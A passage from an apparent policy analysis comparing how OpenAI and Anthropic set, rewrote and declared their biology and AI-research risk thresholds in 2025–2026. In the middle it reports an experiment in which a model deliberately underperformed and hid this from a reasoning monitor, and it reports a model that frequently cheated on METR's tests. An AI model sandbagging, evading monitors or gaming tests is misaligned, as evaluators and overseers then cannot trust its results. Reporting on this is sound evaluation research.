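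It is fairer to compare how OpenAI chose the two lines. For virology, it took the results of 36 experts, found that someone at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, and rounded this to 31% as an estimate for the 80th percentile. Anyone can check or dispute that reasoning. For debugging, OpenAI hasn't published the line, how it chose it, or how many of the 41 faults one researcher could fix alone.

If OpenAI used its virology method for debugging, it would give the same faults to a group of researchers who hadn't seen them and set the threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores. A single researcher might fix far fewer than 32, especially in unfamiliar experiments, and Astra could then be above the threshold. Such a study would be expensive because, at one day per fault, each participant would need 41 working days, or about two months. But it would involve no dangerous work, and OpenAI employs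 the people needed.

A stricter line for AI research could still be right, because debugging is only part of what the assistant described in OpenAI's High threshold would do. But the public can't tell whether OpenAI set the debugging line for this reason, or how close Astra came to it.

Low scores are also useful only if the model is trying. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong on a test of dangerous knowledge, and none on a programming test. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that chose to underperform in secret. It did not report that Astra had held back on the self-improvement tests. But undetected underperformance matters more for self-improvement than for biology, because OpenAI was already treating Astra as High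 in biology and used a low score to keep it below High in self-improvement.

### Who checks OpenAI's assessment

Before Astra, the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* had criticized OpenAI's handling of the category. It pointed out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card, while OpenAI had named two for biology and three for cybersecurity. The post argued that a company with so much money at stake shouldn't decide for itself whether it has reached a threshold that could force it to stop.

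The post also criticized the Critical threshold. If OpenAI waited for six months of progress at five times the normal speed, models would advance by two and a half years' progress before the threshold applied (the post rounds this up to about three). OpenAI has not defined a generation of models or said how many months "several" means. Its alternative test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", has no benchmark. The post proposed that OpenAI halt development when METR's estimate of a model's time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. The author conceded that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but wanted a concrete commitment that an independent body could check.

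OpenAI brought METR back for GPT-5.6, which partly answers the complaint. METR had trouble measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated unusually often, by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts, and according to OpenAI, METR did not consider it a robust measurement. METR relied on other test results and on information from OpenAI, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

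Two months later, OpenAI again reported no outside evaluation of self-improvement for Astra, although SecureBio had tested the model's biological abilities and the security company Irregular had tested its hacking skills. METR's earlier assessments had addressed more extreme possibilities than High. METR considered a tenfold speed-up for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the latter, it predicted low risk if trends held but could not rule out a sudden break in them. OpenAI therefore relied on its own judgment in deciding whether models reached the High threshold, even when METR was involved.

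### If doubt had been enough

Anthropic would still have judged in May 2025 that Opus 4 had not reached the AI research threshold, even if it had treated doubt about AI research as it treated doubt about biology. Opus 4 failed most of the tests, several by a wide margin, and none of the surveyed researchers thought it could replace a junior colleague.

Anthropic ruled out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.5 even though the model scored above the line for ruling it out on Suite 2. With Opus 4, the company had taken the precaution after the biological planning trial because the result was too close, although the score was below the limit it considered acceptable. If Anthropic had relied on its tests the same way in both fields, it would have treated the AI research threshold as possibly reached in November 2025.

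Anthropic had a reasonable defense, because all 18 participants had used the model for their own work and none thought it could do the whole job. No comparable group could say whether a model had helped them make a weapon. Under the earlier rule, the uncertainty s may actually have been smaller for AI research, so Anthropic could have reached a different decision with the same caution k.

This defense is much weaker for Opus 4.6. By then most of the tests had stopped being useful, five of the 16 participants had at first given a worrying answer, and the survey couldn't distinguish a small chance from one just under 50%. A company required to rule out the threshold on the evidence in its own report would have struggled. METR accepted that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation, but it needed other evidence to be confident that the risk was very low.

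If Anthropic had applied the "cannot rule out" rule consistently, it would therefore probably have declared its AI research threshold in November 2025 or February 2026, six to nine months after the biological declaration instead of about a year and a half. On this estimate, Anthropic's different handling of doubt in the two areas accounts for half to two-thirds of the gap. The estimate is rough, partly because the threshold Anthropic declared in November 2026 was worded differently from AI R&D-4.

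The same rule would have made less difference at OpenAI. GPT-5's scores were low, even allowing for the unsolvable problems, and METR raised doubts about its own measurement of GPT-5.6 only in the summer of 2026. If OpenAI had declared High in self-improvement with GPT-5.6 that July, the declaration would have come about four months earlier than it did, or two and a half months earlier if made with Astra in September. At least a year would still have separated OpenAI's biological and self-improvement declarations.

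## How rewriting a threshold changes when it is reached

Rewriting a threshold does not change a company's models, so if the new wording changes whether a model has reached the threshold, the wording must be the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made several such changes, mostly to their thresholds for AI research.

### OpenAI's Medium level

Until April 2025, OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each field. For weapons, Medium meant that a model gave existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat. AI research fell under the category of model autonomy, where Medium meant that a model could do a range of general computing tasks by itself.

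OpenAI first gave a Medium rating for weapons on 12 September 2024, to o1-preview. The o1-preview system card reported that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skills. OpenAI first gave a Medium rating for autonomy on 31 January 2025, to o3-mini, because it was better at coding and research engineering. The gap between the two Medium ratings was about four and a half months, compared with sixteen months for the High level.

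These dates depend on when OpenAI released its models. OpenAI still rated GPT-4o Low for weapons in August 2024, and still rated the full version of o1 Low for autonomy that December. Going by those ratings, models reached Medium in autonomy roughly three to six months after they reached it in weapons.

OpenAI's models also reached Medium in biology before AI research, as the capability-order explanation predicts. But if they had just been more than a year ahead in biology, their lead should have been similar at both levels, and it grew. They took ten months to go from Medium to High in biology and more than twenty-one months in AI research. OpenAI's caution in biology explains part of the difference. High was probably also further from Medium in AI research, since o3-mini still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research when it reached Medium.

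In April 2025 OpenAI cut its risk levels to High and Critical. It also made AI self-improvement a category of its own and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI then had no level to declare for models that had passed Medium but not reached High, however much they improved within that range. This gap lasted three months in biology, until ChatGPT agent, and nineteen months in AI research.

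### Anthropic's demoted autonomy threshold

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, included thresholds for both weapons and autonomy, and reaching either could trigger stronger safeguards. The autonomy threshold concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means that a model can obtain money and computers and keep copies of itself running. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, quotes the cutoff Anthropic used when it tested Claude 3. A model had to pass at least half of a set of tasks, and one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. IAPS objected that it was hard to say what this meant for risk to society.

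In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, the company would run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically apply ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now thought these abilities did not justify ASL-3. The new checkpoint was based on two-to-eight-hour software tasks, and Anthropic added a higher threshold for AI research.

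The exact date when Claude passed the checkpoint is unclear, but the second half of 2025 is a reasonable estimate. Opus 4's results were mixed in May 2025. That November, Opus 4.5 still fell just short on the software problems, although METR put its time horizon at nearly five hours, around the middle of the checkpoint's range.

If the checkpoint had still triggered ASL-3, Opus 4's mixed results could have justified a precautionary declaration in May 2025, alongside the one for weapons. If Anthropic had waited for clearer evidence, the declaration might have come around November. Either way, the two declarations would have been zero to six months apart instead of a year and a half. This is good evidence that where the AI research threshold was set greatly affected the gap. It doesn't show which capability came first, because it compares a lower threshold for software work with an unchanged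 one for weapons.

The October 2024 revision also removed a fixed safety margin. The 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level at which a model would trigger the tests and the level at which it would become dangerous. Anthropic estimated that effective compute was growing 35-fold a year, a rate at which models would cross such a buffer in about six months. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to provide the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its methods. It replaced the buffer with informal forecasts. This change could have delayed declarations in every field, so it probably didn't affect their order much.

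In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into AI R&D-4, for the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, for the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. The split gave each level its own safeguards without making the lower one harder to reach. The larger changes came in 2026.

### Four versions in five months

| Date | AI research | Biological weapons |
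|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Novice threshold kept, and a separate threshold for helping expert-backed teams cause harm far beyond COVID-19 |
| 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI | No change |
| 26 May 2026 | No change | The model in the second threshold must stand in for a world-leading specialist, and the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19 |
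| 8 July 2026 | Progress must also be twice the fastest extended pace seen without significant help from AI | No change |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the policy and dropped AI R&D-4. The new policy's threshold for automated research was close to the old AI R&D-5, which was harder to reach than AI R&D-4.

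Anthropic's February policy kept the concern behind AI R&D-4, which had required a written case about the risks from models with the wrong goals. The policy has a threshold for models that a company relies on heavily and that might sabotage its work. A model meets this threshold if it is "plausible" that it could do serious damage this way, which is much easier to meet than a requirement to automate a job. The threshold covers sabotage but not faster research. Anthropic wrote that it might make sense to add earlier or more measurable thresholds for automated research, but it had not added any by July.

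The February wording was also ambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that "doubling" could mean either that each researcher got twice as much done or that AI itself improved twice as fast. The first is much easier to reach, because doubling researchers' output doesn't double their computing power for experiments. In November 2025, the median estimate from the 18 Anthropic staff surveyed was that Opus 4.5 doubled their output. If Anthropic had accepted the easier reading and trusted those estimates, it would have met the threshold on the day it took effect.

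In April Anthropic specified that it meant a doubling of the pace of progress, with two years' normal growth in one year, as under AI R&D-5. The April version also changed the baseline from the 2018–2024 pace to the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and it applied if the company were to "observe or expect" the doubling.

The July revision excluded cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year without help from AI. Easy improvements have since run out, so models would now improve by only 5 points a year without AI, but with it they still improve by 10. This meets the April test, because progress is twice what it would be without AI, but it fails the July test, which also requires twice the earlier pace, or 20 points a year. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement,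 and that steady progress is little reason to expect any. The July version also requires further acceleration to seem "likely", whereas the April version required only that the trend "could" lead to it.

Anthropic hardly changed the novice threshold during these months, apart from limiting it to chemical and biological weapons. In May, it changed the threshold for more advanced weapons from providing significant help to being able to substitute for one of a few hundred specialists. The new threshold is probably harder for a model to reach, even though Anthropic also lowered the amount of harm required. In both fields, the company rewrote thresholds it had not yet declared and made few changes to the one it had already declared, perhaps because people only notice problems in a definition when they have to apply it to a model close to the threshold. But this means a threshold can keep changing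 as models approach it.

### An estimate of 1.97

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on ai.rud.is, the company still considered the risk from automated research low, but was less sure because its models had saturated the best task-based tests. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

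The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the overall figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

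A year at 1.97 times the old pace produces eleven days less than two years of progress. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to detect that difference, so the indicator could not show that Anthropic was below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

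That was a reasonable best guess, and a company relying on it would not have declared the threshold in August. Anthropic had used a stricter standard in biology. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was about 10% below the limit of 2.8, and the company judged this too close to rule out danger. The figure of 1.97 was only 1.5% below the AI research threshold. With the same caution, Anthropic would have declared that threshold in August, three months earlier than it did.

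In 2025, Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, for AI research as well as weapons. The 2026 policy no longer requires this for AI research, where the threshold applies "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds. In the rule for declaration dates, the value of k written into the policy fell to about zero in February 2026, just as the evidence on AI research was becoming hard to interpret.

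### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR published a broader study on 5 November 2026, the same day as its review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

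METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It based this mainly on how quickly the models' scores rose in each period on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
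|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, Anthropic is well short of a doubling.

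The threshold also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Together, these estimates fall below the threshold. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen to 1.18 without AI. The pace with AI is then only about 1.6 times the pace without it, whereas Anthropic's definition requires a factor of two. The calculation is crude because it assumes that the contributions can be added together, and AI may already have sped up research in the earlier period, which would make the true ratio higher. But it shows that a model index can grow at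 twice its old rate before Anthropic's threshold is met.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The redacted evidence might not have settled the question, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

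### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic announced in the documents for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of the same passage. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

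The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also reported that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's whole research staff. This is compatible with the next day's statement because the system card covers one model, while the threshold can apply to the company's overall pace, including models that don't exist yet.

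Companies have good reason to count expectations, because benchmarks measure finished models and a rise in scores reflects research that people and AI did months earlier. A company that waits for the scores will declare late, and Anthropic had already admitted to missing one acceleration.

But a forecast is much harder to check than a test result. Anthropic hasn't specified which future models it means, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when. METR's list of redacted material includes forecasts for future models, so the public can't see the kind of evidence behind the determination. A company that wanted to avoid a declaration could have produced a slower forecast from the same data, and nobody outside the company could have shown that it was wrong.

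### A different threshold from AI R&D-4

The threshold that Anthropic declared in November derives from AI R&D-5, and neither of the two ways to meet it matches AI R&D-4. One is for models to replace every research scientist and engineer. That is clearly harder than replacing one entry-level researcher, the AI R&D-4 requirement, even though the definition lets the models cost up to five times as much as the people. The other is faster progress, which is harder to compare with AI R&D-4 because it doesn't require a model to replace anyone.

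Suppose entry-level researchers do a quarter of the work on a project, no two people work at the same time, and models learn to do that quarter instantly. The project would then take three-quarters as long, making it 1.33 times as fast, which would meet AI R&D-4 but not the new threshold. If models instead did 60% of everybody's work instantly but could not do anyone's whole job, the project would take 40% as long. It would be 2.5 times as fast, enough for the new threshold but not for AI R&D-4. Both gains would be smaller if experiments are limited by computing power.

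So neither threshold is always lower. The second example is close to METR's objection in May that Anthropic was overlooking large accelerations short of full automation. The new definition covers such accelerations, which AI R&D-4 did not.

Whether a company would declare AI R&D-4 or its replacement reached first depends on how it handles doubt. Anthropic already found AI R&D-4 hard to rule out in February 2026, so a company that acts on doubt would probably have declared it reached up to nine months before the November determination. For such a company, the replacement raised the threshold. A company that waits for proof might still not have declared AI R&D-4 reached by December, because a model that lacks even one required skill stays below it. The new threshold is lower for that company, since a model can meet it while people still do a large part of every job.

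### Expecting a doubling and failing to rule one out

Acting on expectations brings a declaration forward, as caution does in biology. Under the earlier rule, a company that looks L months ahead declares when c(t + L) ≥ θ. If capability grows by r points a month, this is the same as c(t) + r·L ≥ θ, so r·L takes the place of k·s. In the invented example, where models gain 2 points a month, looking three months ahead adds 6 points, the same amount that the developer's caution added in biology.

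Uncertainty still affects the two standards differently. When a company's tests become less reliable, s grows, and a standard that requires ruling out danger makes the company declare sooner. If the company relies on its best forecast instead, it has no reason to change the date, because greater uncertainty can leave the forecast unchanged. In August 2026, Anthropic could not rule out that its pace had doubled, but it did not yet expect or observe a doubling with enough confidence to declare one.

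The definition mixes these standards. AI's role in the doubling only has to be plausible, which is about as loose as the test Anthropic used in biology. The company has to observe or expect the doubling itself, and since July further acceleration has to seem likely. Projections could already count toward AI R&D-5 in 2025, but not toward AI R&D-4, the threshold Anthropic was then struggling to rule out.

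Anthropic therefore made its declarations in both biology and AI research before it had shown that any of its models had the relevant ability. OpenAI's declarations were less alike, because it acted as a precaution in biology and later made a finding in AI research. But it is unclear from the November filing how far ahead Anthropic was looking. If it expected the doubling within weeks, allowing the threshold to be met by an expectation hardly changed the date of the declaration. If it expected the doubling in late 2027, the gap between the two capabilities was much longer than the gap between the declarations.

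## What the order looks like when thresholds are matched in difficulty

Anthropic's May 2025 declaration was about help for people with a basic science background, while its November 2026 declaration was about how fast the company improves its models. To find out which capability came first, we need to know when models could help a beginner in each field and when they could do expert work in each. Cybersecurity is another check, because OpenAI's highest threshold there, like several AI research thresholds, requires a model to work without human help.

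### Help for beginners

In the two trials with novices, models from around mid-2025 made people about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems but no more likely to complete the core virology tasks.

A beginner in machine learning needs almost no manual skill, so if a model can finish a task alone, a beginner can often finish it too by describing the goal and running the model's code. Tests of models working alone are therefore a rough guide to what beginners could do with them, which isn't true in laboratory biology.

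By May 2025 models could do a fair amount alone. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 4 made a small language model train three times as fast. Its time horizon was about 80 minutes, according to figures on LessWrong user tdko's page, and that of OpenAI's o3 was about 90. Those times are how long the tasks take skilled people, so someone with little training might need days for an 80-minute task, or never finish it.

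One way to judge how much this helps is to compare scores with and without the model, as Anthropic did in its biological planning trial. The company considered a fivefold ratio worrying. Suppose one beginner in ten could finish an 80-minute machine-learning task with only the internet, and half could finish it with a model that succeeds half the time. The ratio would be 5. If beginners lost half of those successes through mistakes in using the model, the ratio would still be 2.5, almost the same as the 2.53 that led Anthropic to take precautions with Opus 4. The one in ten is a guess, and the ratio would be much lower for tasks that beginners can already do by following an online tutorial.

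Beginners may well lose much of the benefit, because machine-learning code can run without an error and still give a wrong result, which a beginner may not notice. On the computer-based biology problems, beginners with models often did worse than the models did alone. The estimate for machine learning is based on what models could do, not on a measurement of beginners using them, so it deserves less confidence than the biological results.

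Even so, this evidence gives little support to the view that biology came first. By mid-2025, models seem to have given beginners significant help with computer work in both fields. Laboratory work should count too, since nobody can make a biological weapon on a computer alone. If it is included, AI research was probably ahead, because beginners using models made only modest progress in the lab.

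### Trials with working developers

Models can do well in tests and still be of little use to people at work, as METR found in a study of software developers. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster.

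Anthropic made its biological declaration during those months. If models were already doing much useful work in AI research by then, as the threshold-placement explanation predicts, they should have sped up skilled programmers. The slowdown is therefore evidence against that prediction, but not strong evidence, because the developers knew their own code very well and so had the least to gain, and because maintaining open-source software is different from running machine-learning experiments.

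METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The table converts the change in time into a change in speed.

| Group | Time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
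| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

Neither follow-up result clearly differs from no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

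*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), suggests that AI sped up developers' work modestly, even where they expected a large gain. The estimated speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. But the analysis can't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

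METR's view had changed by early 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as causing material acceleration. METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method on seven of its technical staff. It used a model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code in January 2026, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher behind the analysis treated these figures as a soft upper limit and thought the real productivity gain was substantially lower. People who can delegate easily also take on work they would otherwise have skipped, so some of the estimated savings are on tasks of little value.

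METR's developer trials measured how quickly professionals did work they could have done anyway, while the virology trial counted how many beginners succeeded at all. The results can't be put on one scale, because a model could greatly widen what a beginner can do and still slow down an expert. In both cases, though, models of mid-2025 helped people less in practice than their test scores suggested. If OpenAI and Anthropic had waited for a randomized trial to show significant help before declaring a threshold, they would not have declared one in either field in 2025.

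The developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed, so the Anthropic staff's estimate that Opus 4.5 had doubled their output also deserves some caution. The staff had a newer model and more practice with it, so they may have estimated more accurately. But an estimate from November 2025 can't show that models were already far along in AI research when the biological risk level was declared.

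### Expert-level work

In September 2026 OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra against its Critical threshold for biology, which includes helping experts develop new threats. The assessment used four tests of whether the model could predict the results of biological experiments. Astra scored below OpenAI's indicative threshold on all four.

On a test about variants of a virus used in gene therapy, Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results. The threshold was 0.600, and a simple method based on a freely available protein model scored 0.288, so Astra covered about three-quarters of the distance from that method's score to the threshold. It was further from the threshold on a test about how small changes affect a human protein, scoring 0.40 against 0.60. On a test about the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria, where a lower score is better, Astra scored 13.13 and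 the threshold was 9.40.

Astra had also improved little on some of this work since GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. Sol scored 0.529 on the gene-therapy test, practically the same as Astra. Astra did improve on the protein test, where Sol had scored 0.30. On an older DNA design test that OpenAI was about to retire, Astra scored 11.27%, slightly below Sol's 13.7%, against a threshold of 90%.

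AI research looked quite different that month. Three days after Astra's system card, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks.

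In the Astra tests, SecureBio asked models to rebuild AI systems for biology from the published papers describing them, a task that draws on both fields. A version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. Astra could therefore do much of the machine learning involved in biology, but it still fell short in predicting what living things would do.

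But the biological tests may be harder for reasons mostly unrelated to expertise. A model trying to speed up a training program can run it, see the result and try again. In the biological tests, the model has to predict measurements other people have made, using limited data and without doing an experiment. OpenAI also called several of its thresholds preliminary and said they were difficult to set. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

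Original work in AI research is a fairer comparison with new biological threats than optimization is, and models did badly at it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that depends on judgment. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities.

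So AI research was ahead of biology in skilled work on well-defined problems, but models hadn't shown the originality of a top expert in either field. The lead would probably be larger for a professional's whole job. Biologists spend much of their time on bench work, which a language model can't do without robots, while AI researchers do nearly everything on a computer.

It is harder to judge which field was ahead when AI helps experts rather than replaces them. OpenAI collected cases in which GPT-5 helped scientists, including immunologists who had spent months trying to explain a puzzling change in human immune cells. If such help was common in biology when AI barely sped up experienced programmers, biology might have been ahead at this level. But METR averaged over every task the developers submitted, while OpenAI chose its cases because they went well, and a similar selection from software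 would look just as impressive.

Anthropic's declarations show the same order for advanced work, with AI research before expert-level biology, if only findings count. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not meet its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and later in 2026 it declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. The order is reversed under a lower standard of proof that also counts precautions, because Anthropic had already added protections against novel weapons.

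### Cybersecurity as a third field

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, seven months after it had done so in biology. That model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which is built for programming. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extended the rating to a general-purpose model and reported that this model had no "plausible chance" of reaching High in self-improvement.

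The Critical rating in cybersecurity followed on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach this level. It can find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. A model can reach High in self-improvement by helping OpenAI's researchers as much as a good mid-career assistant would, which requires neither full independence nor a new kind of work. Yet OpenAI declared Critical in cybersecurity eleven weeks before High in self-improvement.

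If threshold placement alone explained the order, we would expect the less demanding threshold to come first. The cybersecurity case is therefore evidence that placement isn't the whole explanation, provided that Critical in cybersecurity is the harder of the two thresholds.

It looks harder from the tests. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and watched only for safety and to confirm the results. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Few human specialists could do this alone in that time.

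A hacker has to succeed only once, and a failed attempt matters little if nobody notices it. OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 subagents, which are copies working on parts of the problem, and it is easy to check whether an attack works. A research assistant that fails half the time wastes the researcher's time, and the threshold for self-improvement depends on how much a model helps on average, across every researcher and many kinds of work. A model with brilliant but uneven abilities could therefore reach Critical in cybersecurity before High in self-improvement, even though the first sounds more extreme. On this view, the order still depends on how OpenAI defined its thresholds.

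The threshold refers to "many" systems, so a few successes are not supposed to be enough, but OpenAI seems to have accepted mixed evidence. Irregular, the outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI still declared the threshold reached, relying on its own experts' results. But for self-improvement, it cited the bugs Astra failed to fix as a sign that the model was still below High.

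The announcement of the research intern makes the self-improvement rating harder to interpret. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every day of human work. In hours, that is more than one full-time assistant per researcher, but the agents often needed help. Over the previous six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An intern who needs that much supervision is not a strong mid-career engineer, so the announcement and the rating are compatible. But mid-career engineers also ask questions and need correction, and OpenAI has not published how much intervention its threshold allows.

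OpenAI also changed its assessment quickly, from seeing no plausible chance of High in March to declaring it in November, a little over eight months later. It made the March statement before it replaced tests that included unsolvable problems, and at a time when Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out its own AI research threshold. Fast progress could explain the change, as could an overconfident assessment in March.

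This is moderate evidence that hacking ability developed ahead of general research ability. It is weaker evidence about the eleven weeks between the declarations, because Astra may already have been very near the self-improvement threshold in September. The cybersecurity case is also weak evidence about biology, because hacking and AI research both draw on programming. But it does show that a developer can declare a threshold requiring full independence before one that requires only help, so the difference between a helper and a replacement can't explain every order of declarations.

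### Eighteen months in doublings

About eighteen months passed between the first biological declaration, in May 2025, and the AI research declarations of November 2026. How much AI improved in that time depends on the rate used. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave slower rates based on earlier models.

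| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, from Kinniment and colleagues | 5.0 | 32 times |
| 135 days, ryan_greenblatt's figure for 2025 | 4.1 | 17 times |
| 210 days, ryan_greenblatt's long-run figure | 2.6 | 6 times |

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, though the later figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks. Growth from the 80 minutes measured for Opus 4 to 27 hours is about 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. This direct comparison agrees reasonably well with the two faster rates, but it is inexact because the tasks changed.

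The trend is better established than the figures for individual models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, or over three and a half doublings. The interval is wide partly because few long tasks had known human times. In the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

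In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The number of doublings in the gap is therefore fairly reliable, unless METR recruited better people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

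However, not every doubling adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. The whole gap between the declarations lies in that range, so the five doublings probably represent a real increase in difficulty.

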